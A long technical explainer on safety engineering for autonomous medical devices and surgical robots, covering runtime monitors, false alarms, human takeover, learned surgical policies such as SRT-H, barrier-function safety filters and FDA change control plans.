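If the maximum is 10 litres, the level is 9 litres and decisions are 2 seconds apart, the inflow may be at most 0.5 litres per second. The controller monitor, the first of three checks, compares each command with this permitted range before the valves move. It replaces any command outside the range with one that the proof covers.

The model monitor compares the current reading with the level predicted from the previous cycle. If the level was 6 litres and the inflow 0.5 litres per second for 2 seconds, the level should now be 7 litres. A reading of 7.6 litres is still far below the maximum, but it does not match the model. A valve may be stuck, or the sensor may be wrong. The proof therefore no longer applies to this tank, and the system starts its fallback action. In practice, the monitor has to allow some deviation, because no real tank follows the equation exactly.

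A prediction monitor checks whether a command will remain safe even if the real inflow deviates from it. If the real inflow can exceed the command by 0.1 litres per second, the highest safe command at a level of 9 litres is 0.4 litres per second. A system that passed this check in the previous cycle is still safe when the model monitor detects a deviation, provided the deviation was within the assumed bound.

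Checking directly for an overflow would be simpler but useless, because the check would fail only after the tank had overflowed. Mitsch and Platzer use a theorem prover to derive the three conditions and to prove that the original safety result covers any run that satisfies them. The most demanding calculations take place before the system runs, so each check during operation requires only simple arithmetic. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), the method differs from Simplex in that the developers prove the monitors correct and check the whole model, not only the controller's decisions. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems whose sensors only partly reveal the true state.

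*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) also addresses the gap between a verified design and the program that runs. It generates an executable controller and its monitors from the verified model, with proofs for the steps in between, and has been tested on commodity robotics hardware. The proofs assume that the physical surroundings behave as the model describes, and the monitors check this assumption during operation.

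Comparing a robot's measured behavior with the assumptions in its safety proof works well for the motion of a surgical tool. If the proof assumes that the brake decelerates the tool at 500 mm/s² and a routine stop achieves only 400 mm/s², the robot can detect the difference long before it needs the brake in an emergency. The method is harder to apply to drug treatment because patients respond slowly and differently from one another. The developer therefore has to permit large deviations from the expected response, and a real fault may stay within the permitted range for minutes.

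The safety proof for the fallback action relies on the same model that has just failed the monitor's check. Mitsch and Platzer can therefore guarantee safety only if the real system's deviation from the model stays within a known bound. Without a bound, the monitor still detects deviations when it takes a measurement, but the fallback action is no longer guaranteed to keep the system safe. For example, braking is a sensible response to a wrong position reading, but not to a broken brake.

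### The cost of false alarms

A monitor that checks a robot every 10 milliseconds makes 360,000 checks in a one-hour operation. If each check has a 1 in a million chance of a false alarm, about 30% of operations will have at least one. If real faults occur in 1 of 1,000 operations, staff will see about 300 operations with false alarms for each one with a real fault. They may come to assume that every alarm is false, or stop using the device. Agler lists the second reaction, in which users distrust or reject an autonomous system, among the risks of autonomy.

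Each false alarm also triggers a fallback mode, which may carry its own risk, as with the needle in the liver. Developers can require three failed checks in a row before the device reacts. This prevents most false alarms from brief disturbances but delays the reaction by 20 milliseconds, during which a tool moving at 20 mm/s travels 0.4 mm. It doesn't help with longer disturbances, because an electric scalpel, for example, can interfere with a brain monitor for several seconds and make every check fail.

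The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what the fallback does. Frequent false alarms are acceptable in a milling robot that pauses for a second and resumes, but not in an insulin system that wakes its user every night, because a tired user may switch it off.

### How well people supervise automation

Few studies seem to have directly measured how quickly clinicians take over from an automatic treatment device. The clearest medical experiment on automation bias is a study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning. In the study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

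| Readers' experience | Correct without a wrong suggestion | Correct with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Long | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. These readers could study a still image before deciding. A surgeon watching a moving cutter has less time, but may see physical signs of trouble that an on-screen suggestion doesn't provide. Also, 30% of the suggestions were wrong, a much higher share than any approved treatment device could have, so the figures don't show how often a surgeon would miss a rare error.

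*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* reports a physical simulation in which 38 physicians made decisions with an AI that gave advice rather than treating patients automatically.

*Prediction of surgery start for automated anesthesia using draping detection* argues that research on automated anaesthesia has concentrated on control during the operation and largely overlooked the need for anaesthetists to switch modes by hand. This gap matters for current practice because companies in Japan have promoted automated anaesthesia systems since 2023.

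Most figures for takeover times come from driving. Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 driving studies in 2019 and found a mean takeover time of 2.7 seconds, with study averages ranging from under 1 second to almost 20. *Risk-Aware Fault-Tolerant Multisensor Fusion for Human–Machine Decision Support in Autonomous Navigation* reports a mean response of 4.83 seconds for ships in confined waters, but from only two operators and sixteen events. These times don't transfer directly to an operating room, because a driver usually has to steer or brake, whereas an anaesthetist may first have to work out whether the patient, the drug line or the sensor has changed.

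Laboratory work shows that people monitor an automatic system less attentively when its reliability is constant. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people without pilot training performed flight-related tasks while an automatic system monitored engine gauges. They detected about 82% of the system's failures when its reliability varied, but only about 33% when its reliability was constant. A medical device that has worked in the same way for months is more like the constant-reliability system.

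The type of failure may affect when a supervisor intervenes more than the supervisor's experience does. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) compared when novice, intermediate and experienced operators intervened as a mobile robot failed in four scenarios. The scenario had a larger effect on timing than expertise (partial eta squared, a measure of effect size, was 0.31 for scenario and 0.10 for expertise). Novices relied on obvious signs, such as a robot stuck near a wall. Operators who were familiar with the robot could give it more time to recover by itself. Although waiting is useful with a slow vehicle, it would be dangerous with a surgical robot cutting beside an artery.

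Developers can reduce the supervisor's workload by letting the robot ask for help. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) points out that a person who must decide when to intervene has to watch continuously and predict the robot's next action. The robot in this study estimates its own uncertainty and asks a person to intervene when it is high. This removes much of the burden of watching, but it fails when the robot makes an error while its estimated uncertainty is low, so it cannot replace a separate monitor.

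Automation may also leave each supervisor with more patients. Agler mentions closed-loop ventilation as a way for caregivers to look after more people during a pandemic. If a network fault puts six ventilators into fallback mode at once, and a nurse needs three minutes for each, the last patient waits 15 minutes for the nurse. A fallback mode tested with one nurse and one patient might not remain safe for that long.

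### What a supervisor can still do

When single actions are too fast to stop, a supervisor can do the most before the device starts. The surgeon can check the plan, the registration and the position of the tool, and an anaesthetist can check that the sensor works and that the patient belongs to the group the device was tested for. Both can set limits and refuse to start the device. The FDA recommends that manufacturers define the conditions for starting, which it calls entrance criteria, and show them to the user.

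During treatment, a supervisor can watch for developments slow enough for a person to react to, such as a dose that keeps rising, a pump that stays at its maximum, repeated corrections by a monitor, or blood where there should be none. The supervisor can also change the target, end automatic control when the treatment no longer suits the patient, and deal with complications that the device doesn't measure. For example, an anaesthetist can open a blocked airway while the automatic system controls the drug.

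A person can realistically be expected to take over from a fallback mode if the manufacturer has shown that T_safe is long enough for the people who will be present. *The robotic PIANO*, a review of human factors in robotic surgery, recommends specifying the operating conditions, handover plan, failure modes, override rights and accountable supervisor for each automated function. Naming one supervisor matters because several people in an operating room may hear an alarm and each may expect another to respond.

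That person also has to be able to continue the treatment by hand. *Augmenting colonoscopy with artificial intelligence and robotic assistance* says that clinicians who move from performing a task to supervising it need enough practical skill to intervene. The FDA suggests practice sessions in which trainees experience failed automation, missed alerts and their own complacency. A hospital could add regular operations without the robot, so that surgeons who have to finish by hand have recent practice.

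## Surgical robots that learn their actions from data

A surgeon who takes over from a bone-milling robot can look up the path it was following. A learned policy computes each movement from the latest camera images, so the surgeon has no such path to look up. Learned policies have clipped and cut tissue in research, and one robot on the US market uses machine learning to steer the camera that films the operation.

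### A learned camera assistant

The Maestro, made by the French company Moon Surgical, has two motorised arms that hold the camera and instruments for keyhole surgery. The surgeon moves an instrument by its handle, and the arm keeps it in place when the surgeon lets go. In March 2025, the FDA cleared an optional function called ScoPilot (K242323), which makes the camera follow the tip of an instrument the surgeon has chosen (FDA, 2025).

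A machine-learning model finds the tip in the video, and other software plans the camera's movement. Moon Surgical fixed the model before release, so it does not change during use. The arms have limits on speed, acceleration, motor current and torque, and brakes engage if the power fails. If the model makes a wrong detection, the camera can move in the wrong direction, but only within those limits.

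The company tested the model on separate videos that included instrument brands absent from the training data. It set minimum values for precision (the share of detections that are correct) and recall (the share of instrument tips that the model finds), and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for each had to meet its minimum. The public summary gives neither the minimum values nor the results. The company also measured latency, fed the software faulty images, and tested the system on cadavers and with users.

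One of the Maestro's predicates was the Autolap, an older camera robot that found instrument tips without machine learning. According to the submission, the two methods are substantially equivalent. This is reasonable for a camera, because the surgeon would notice either method's errors in the same way.

A cutting error leaves the surgeon much less time to intervene than a camera error. Suppose the camera shows an area 80 mm wide and drifts sideways at 20 mm/s. An instrument in the middle of the picture disappears after 2 seconds, and the surgeon, who is watching the picture, can stop cutting and pull the camera back. A blade moving at the same speed reaches a vessel 2 mm away in 0.1 second, and nobody can undo the cut. A camera error can still cause an injury if the view shifts while the surgeon is cutting, but the surgeon still controls the blade.

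*Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a 2026 review, calls control of the view a natural place to introduce autonomy because it relieves surgeons of routine work without replacing their judgement. Research systems go further than the Maestro. The system in *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* controlled the view throughout complete soft-tissue operations in living subjects, with better view quality and a lower reported workload than human assistance.

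A learned function that cuts tissue might not qualify for the Maestro's route to market. Agler warns that adding autonomy can change a device's classification, and that a Class II device may then need premarket approval.

### From recorded operations to motion

Most of the learned policies described below use imitation learning. An operator performs a task many times while a computer records the camera image o and the instrument's motion a at each moment. Training then adjusts the parameters θ of a neural network π to make its output resemble the recorded motion, for example by minimising

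Σ |π_θ(o_i) − a_i|²

over all recorded moments i. The trained network receives a new image and computes a motion for it.

In *FlowScope* (2026), that motion consists of 13 numbers for each robot arm: three for the change in position, nine for the orientation and one for the gripper angle. The policy in *Learning Surgical Robotic Manipulation with 3D Spatial Priors* (2026) computes movements relative to the camera from a pair of images taken side by side. A command such as "2 mm to the left in the picture" doesn't require matching a scan to the patient's body, so it avoids the registration errors described earlier. But the network has to judge depth from the images, and errors in that judgement are harder to measure separately.

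When a robot trained to copy an operator makes a small mistake, the next image differs from those in the recordings, which makes another mistake more likely. Developers therefore let the trained policy run, have a person take over when it begins to fail, and add the corrections to the training data. For one needle task, the *FlowScope* team recorded 557 demonstrations and then 341 corrections from moments when the policy began to miss the needle.

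Suitable recordings are scarce because ordinary keyhole surgery produces a video but no record of how the instruments moved. *SurgVIL* (2026) estimates those movements from the video, but according to a rabbit study described below, such methods have position errors of 6 to 12 mm. Robots that surgeons steer from a console can record the movements directly. *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (2026) describes an open dataset of recordings from 99 gallbladder removals in patients.

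### The SRT-H gallbladder experiments

The best-known learned surgical policy is the Surgical Robot Transformer-Hierarchy (SRT-H), from Johns Hopkins University. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested it on the part of a gallbladder removal in which the robot clips and cuts two tubes.

The team's project page, *SRT-H* (2025), reports about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 pig gallbladders. heise online's *Surgical robot performs gallbladder surgery independently* reports 17 hours of video. If both figures describe the same data, the average demonstration lasts about 3.4 seconds, so it covers a short movement rather than a whole operation. Some demonstrations began with a deliberate mistake, such as a missed grasp, and showed how to recover from it.

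SRT-H has two networks: a high-level policy that selects an instruction in ordinary language, and a low-level policy that converts the instruction and camera images into motion. The high-level policy also generates a correction, such as "move the right gripper away from me", and sets a flag that determines whether the low-level policy receives the correction or the original instruction. A person can also give spoken commands and corrections, according to Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig*.

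Without human intervention, the robot completed the task on all eight test gallbladders, none of which it had been trained on. As calculated earlier, eight successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%. The organs were also outside the body, so they did not bleed or move with breathing. In a separate demonstration, the policy still performed well when the team used red dye to imitate blood, although the training data contained nothing like it. The dye changed how the tissue looked, but the robot did not have to close a bleeding vessel.

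Self-correction matters because a long task offers many chances to fail. If a procedure has ten steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, all ten succeed in 60% of procedures. If the robot recovers from four out of five failures, the figure rises to 90%. In one of the team's examples, the robot reached for both tubes with the clip applier, and the high-level policy redirected it to one. This worked because the clip had not yet closed, but no instruction could have reversed a cut through the wrong tube.

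A robot with a 100% success rate can still have made many errors that it corrected in time. The number and type of these errors would be more informative for a safety argument than the eight successes, because an error that is harmless before a clip closes may cause an injury during cutting.

SRT-H took longer than a human surgeon but achieved comparable results, according to Electronics360. Its slower speed would give a supervisor more time to intervene, but that time would shrink if developers made the robot faster.

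The definition of success also matters. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which evaluates policies on similar gallbladder tasks, counts a cut as successful if the robot holds the gallbladder, places the scissors between the second and third clips, pulls the duct slightly away and closes the scissors. These criteria do not cover damage to nearby tissue.

### Live animals and other results from 2026

The strongest 2026 result for cutting comes from live rabbits. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) attached sensors to a surgeon's hand-held instruments and recorded 849 usable demonstrations of appendix removal in four rabbits. They trained a policy on these recordings to control two robot arms, and it completed the operation in three of four other rabbits. This included the final cut by electrosurgery, which heats tissue by passing a high-frequency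 current through it. One failure in four attempts is compatible with a failure rate of up to 75%.

The surgeon supervised the robot and selected each phase of the operation. The team had trained another network to recognise the phase from the video, but it failed with the endoscope used in the robotic operations. Current could flow through the instrument only if its jaws were closed, the policy's signal exceeded a threshold twice in a row, the system was armed and an operator's interlock permitted it. These conditions prevent some accidental burns, but they can't detect whether the jaws are holding the right tissue.

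The robot followed each plan for 0.6 seconds before switching to a new one. At the controller's speed limit of 50 mm/s, the tool could travel 30 mm in that time. An attentive surgeon might react within 0.6 seconds, but not before the tool had crossed a gap of a few millimetres.

Yee and colleagues also compared 31 designs in a simulator before choosing one. The designs that reproduced the recorded movements most accurately tended to behave less safely when they controlled the simulated robot, possibly because a network can copy recordings well by relying on a pattern that doesn't help it act. For example, the team did not give the network the position of the instrument's jaws, because it would have learned to keep closing them whenever they were already closed.

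In *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to grab, pull and release the thread while a surgeon sews. They compared 28 trained models, and the best completed 92% of stitches in a live trial with a surgeon. That may be useful for an assistant whose missed grasp delays the surgeon by a few seconds, but a robot that failed at the same rate when cutting would make an error about once in every 12 cuts.

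### Why the usual proofs do not carry over

The proofs described earlier start from a known state, such as the distance between a tool and an artery. A learned policy usually receives an image, and different states can produce the same image. Suppose an artery lies under 1 mm of fat in one patient and 5 mm in another, and the surface looks identical in both. A policy that uses only the image will choose the same cut for both patients. A cut 2 mm deep would open the artery in the first patient but not in the second. More training on images cannot solve this if the images don't show the artery's depth.

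A proof also needs equations for how the tissue responds. Soft tissue stretches, slips and tears, and its properties change as the robot cuts it. Yee and colleagues simulated tissue with stiffness values from 12 to 30 kilopascals, which they did not fit to the actual organ. The same pull stretches the softest tissue in this range 2.5 times as far as the stiffest. They used the simulator to compare designs, not to prove how the robot would behave in an animal. *Adaptive Control of the Redundant Axis of a Surgical Robot* describes an earlier policy for cutting soft material that was accurate in simulation but occasionally caused entanglement or deformed the material on a real robot.

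The network's size also makes verification difficult. Many networks contain units that are either on or off for a given input, and an exact analysis has to consider which combinations can occur. Just 64 such units allow up to 2^64 (about 18 billion billion) combinations. Verification software can rule out many combinations at once, but the image-processing part of the rabbit policy alone has 85.7 million parameters, and exact analysis of a network this large is beyond current methods.

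Even with unlimited computing power, researchers would still have to decide which images the proof should cover. The rabbit policy receives images of 320 by 192 pixels, and almost every arrangement of those pixels is meaningless noise. Nobody has a mathematical description of the arrangements that show a living abdomen.

### A safety filter around a learned policy

Developers can avoid analysing the policy by adding a command filter of the kind described earlier. The Safety-guaranteed Surgical Policy, or SSP, combines such a filter with a learned model of the robot's motion. Hu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *SSP*, use the tool's position and orientation as the state s and its commanded velocity as the action a:

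ds/dt = f(s) + g(s) × a + ε

A small neural network learns f and g from demonstrations, and ε is the remaining error. The team measures the largest errors in the predicted rate of change and the predicted next state. It then uses a barrier function to keep the tool out of a no-go zone. The filter must satisfy the barrier inequality even if both errors are at their largest.

For a tool moving straight towards a boundary, this limits the approach speed u to

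u ≤ γ × (x − E_s) − E_r

where x is the estimated distance, E_s is the largest position error, E_r is the largest speed error and γ sets how early the filter intervenes. Suppose γ is 5 per second, E_s is 0.2 mm and E_r is 3 mm/s. At a distance of 4 mm, the filter permits 16 mm/s instead of the 20 mm/s it would permit with a perfect model. At 0.8 mm, it permits no further approach. If the true speed error can reach 5 mm/s, the tool may end up as much as 0.4 mm beyond the boundary.

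A further barrier keeps the tool close to positions that occurred in the demonstrations, where the learned model should be more accurate.

Hu and colleagues tested three controllers in simulation. One learned by trial and error guided by demonstrations, another learned by imitation, and the third followed a planned path. The tasks included picking up a needle and retrieving gauze, with a cylinder or a sphere as the no-go zone. The table gives results for the cylinder, from 60 runs per setting.

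| Task and controller | Collisions without filter | Collisions with filter | Task completed without collision, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needle, trial and error | 98% | 0% | 87% |
| Needle, imitation | 100% | 5% | 12% |
| Needle, path follower | 100% | 0% | 88% |
| Gauze, trial and error | 72% | 0% | 68% |
| Gauze, imitation | 75% | 18% | 20% |
| Gauze, path follower | 98% | 0% | 98% |

The filter prevented most collisions, but the imitation policy rarely completed either task safely, probably because the filter pushed the tool into positions the policy had not learned to continue from. In surgery, an interrupted task can also harm the patient.

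On a real da Vinci research robot, the trial-and-error policy entered the no-go zone in all ten trials without the filter and in none of the ten with it. Ten trials are too few to rule out a violation rate of up to 26% with the filter.

Hu and colleagues also present a theorem that the robot stays safe if it starts safe. Some collisions still occurred in simulation, so the theorem's assumptions did not hold in every run. One assumption is that the model's errors stay within the measured maximum while the robot stays near the demonstrations, but the error in a new run can exceed the maximum from past runs. With 60 comparable past runs, the chance of this is 1 in 61. The filter can also change the error by changing where the tool goes. In the needle task with the imitation policy, the largest speed error was about 4.5 times as high with the filter as without it.

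The theorem also requires that, in every state the robot reaches, some command satisfies both barriers. Hu and colleagues do not prove that such a command always exists, which is the gap that *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* criticises. There may be no such command if, for example, the only way around a no-go zone leads too far from the demonstrations.

The no-go zones were fixed shapes in known positions, and the constraint applied only to the position of the tool's tip, not to the shaft or the force on the tissue. SSP can make a learned policy respect a boundary only if someone has already located it. The team leaves detection of no-go zones from images to future work, so the theorem doesn't solve the problem of the artery hidden under fat.

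### Keeping the instrument in view

The 2025 camera controller by Wang and colleagues has an easier quantity to protect. Its safe set is a circle in the image, and the camera measures directly whether the instrument is inside it. The barrier function is

h = r² − |s − s_c|²

where s is the instrument's position in the image, s_c is the centre of the circle and r is its radius.

Like SSP, the controller learns from data how the robot's motion differs from its equations. It estimates an average error and a standard deviation σ for each situation, whereas SSP uses the largest past error. It corrects for the average and shrinks the circle's radius from r to r − βσ, where β sets the degree of caution, so the circle shrinks further when the model's predictions are less certain. With a radius of 400 pixels, a σ of 20 and a β of 2, the instrument has to stay within 360 pixels of the centre.

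In simulation, the instrument stayed in view 61.73% of the time with no visibility constraint, 98.97% with an ordinary barrier function, and 99.98% when the learned correction was added. On a commercial robot with a phantom, the complete method kept the instrument in view 99.92% of the time. A simpler controller that constantly centred the instrument kept it in view 100% of the time in part of the task, but it moved the camera much more and made the picture jitter.

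The guarantee assumes that errors are normally distributed. Because it is probabilistic, it allows occasional violations, whereas the SSP theorem allows none as long as its error bounds hold. A visibility of 99.92% means about half a second out of view in a ten-minute task, which is probably acceptable for a camera. But a blade on the wrong side of a boundary for half a second could cut an artery, so a developer can't justify a cutting robot with the same percentage.

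### When the manufacturer retrains the model

Retraining can change a network's response to images unrelated to the new data. Suppose a model finds the instrument tip in 970 of 1,000 test images, and a retrained version finds it in 980. The new version may have gained 25 images and lost 15. If those 15 all show the same instrument, surgeons who use that instrument are worse off, even though the average has improved. A clean safety record for the old version is therefore only limited evidence that the new one is safe.

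US law lets manufacturers make some updates under a predetermined change control plan, without a new submission each time. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the intended changes, the tests for them and the results the new version must achieve. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. In June 2025, the FDA cleared such a plan for the Maestro's camera function (FDA, 2025).

The plan allows Moon Surgical to retrain the model with new data so that it detects known types of instrument more accurately and recognises more brands. The company may also add one new type, cautery hooks, which cut or seal tissue with heat. Each new version must pass the same kinds of test as the original, with equivalent performance requirements. Users receive a release note and a new manual, and a company employee installs the software. If the company departs from the plan in a way that could significantly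 affect safety or effectiveness, it needs a new clearance.

The plan does not allow the robot to learn during operations. Every hospital uses a fixed version until the company installs the next one, so incident reports can be matched to a version.

This arrangement suits a model that finds instruments, because the company can run every new version on the same stored videos and count the errors. A cutting policy is harder to retest this way because its movements change what the camera shows next, and a stored video cannot show the results of a different cut. The rabbit study's comparison of designs also suggests that a policy can match recordings more closely and still behave less safely. A change plan for a cutting policy would therefore need new tests in which the policy controls a robot. If the developer had to show again that the policy fails in no more than 1 of 1,000 procedures, each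 update would require about 3,000 procedures without a failure.

Regulators have not yet decided what those tests should be. The FDA's 2023 guidance on physiologic closed-loop devices gives no specific recommendations on machine learning, and its 2026 draft on surgical robots excludes autonomous ones.

### Variation between patients and unpredictable failures

Supporters of learned policies argue that engineers cannot write rules for every shape, colour and texture of tissue. STAR, the bowel-stitching robot, relied on markers and planned stitches, and it still missed when tissue was swollen. SRT-H worked without markers on eight gallbladders it had not been trained on, and it recovered from several kinds of mistake. Developers can also add recordings of a difficult case without working out a rule for it. If hand-written controllers cannot cope with ordinary variation, insisting on them could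 deprive patients of a robot that performs better overall.

The opposing argument is that developers can't easily predict where a learned policy will fail. If a brake on a milling robot loses half its strength, an engineer can calculate how much further the tool will travel. No similar calculation would have predicted that the phase-recognition network in the rabbit study would fail with another endoscope. Such a failure can also affect every patient treated with the new equipment, while the test results from the old equipment still look excellent.

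Both arguments are sound, and which matters more depends on what each controller does when it reaches its limits. Suppose a hand-written controller stops in 1 of 20 operations because the tissue is unfamiliar, and a surgeon finishes by hand. A learned policy completes every operation but cuts the wrong structure in 1 of 500. Most patients would probably prefer the hand-written controller, even though it is less capable. The learned policy is more attractive if it can recognise unfamiliar tissue and stop, or if it controls only actions that a surgeon can reverse, such as moving a camera or holding tissue aside. So far, the evidence for such uses is much stronger than for unsupervised cutting.
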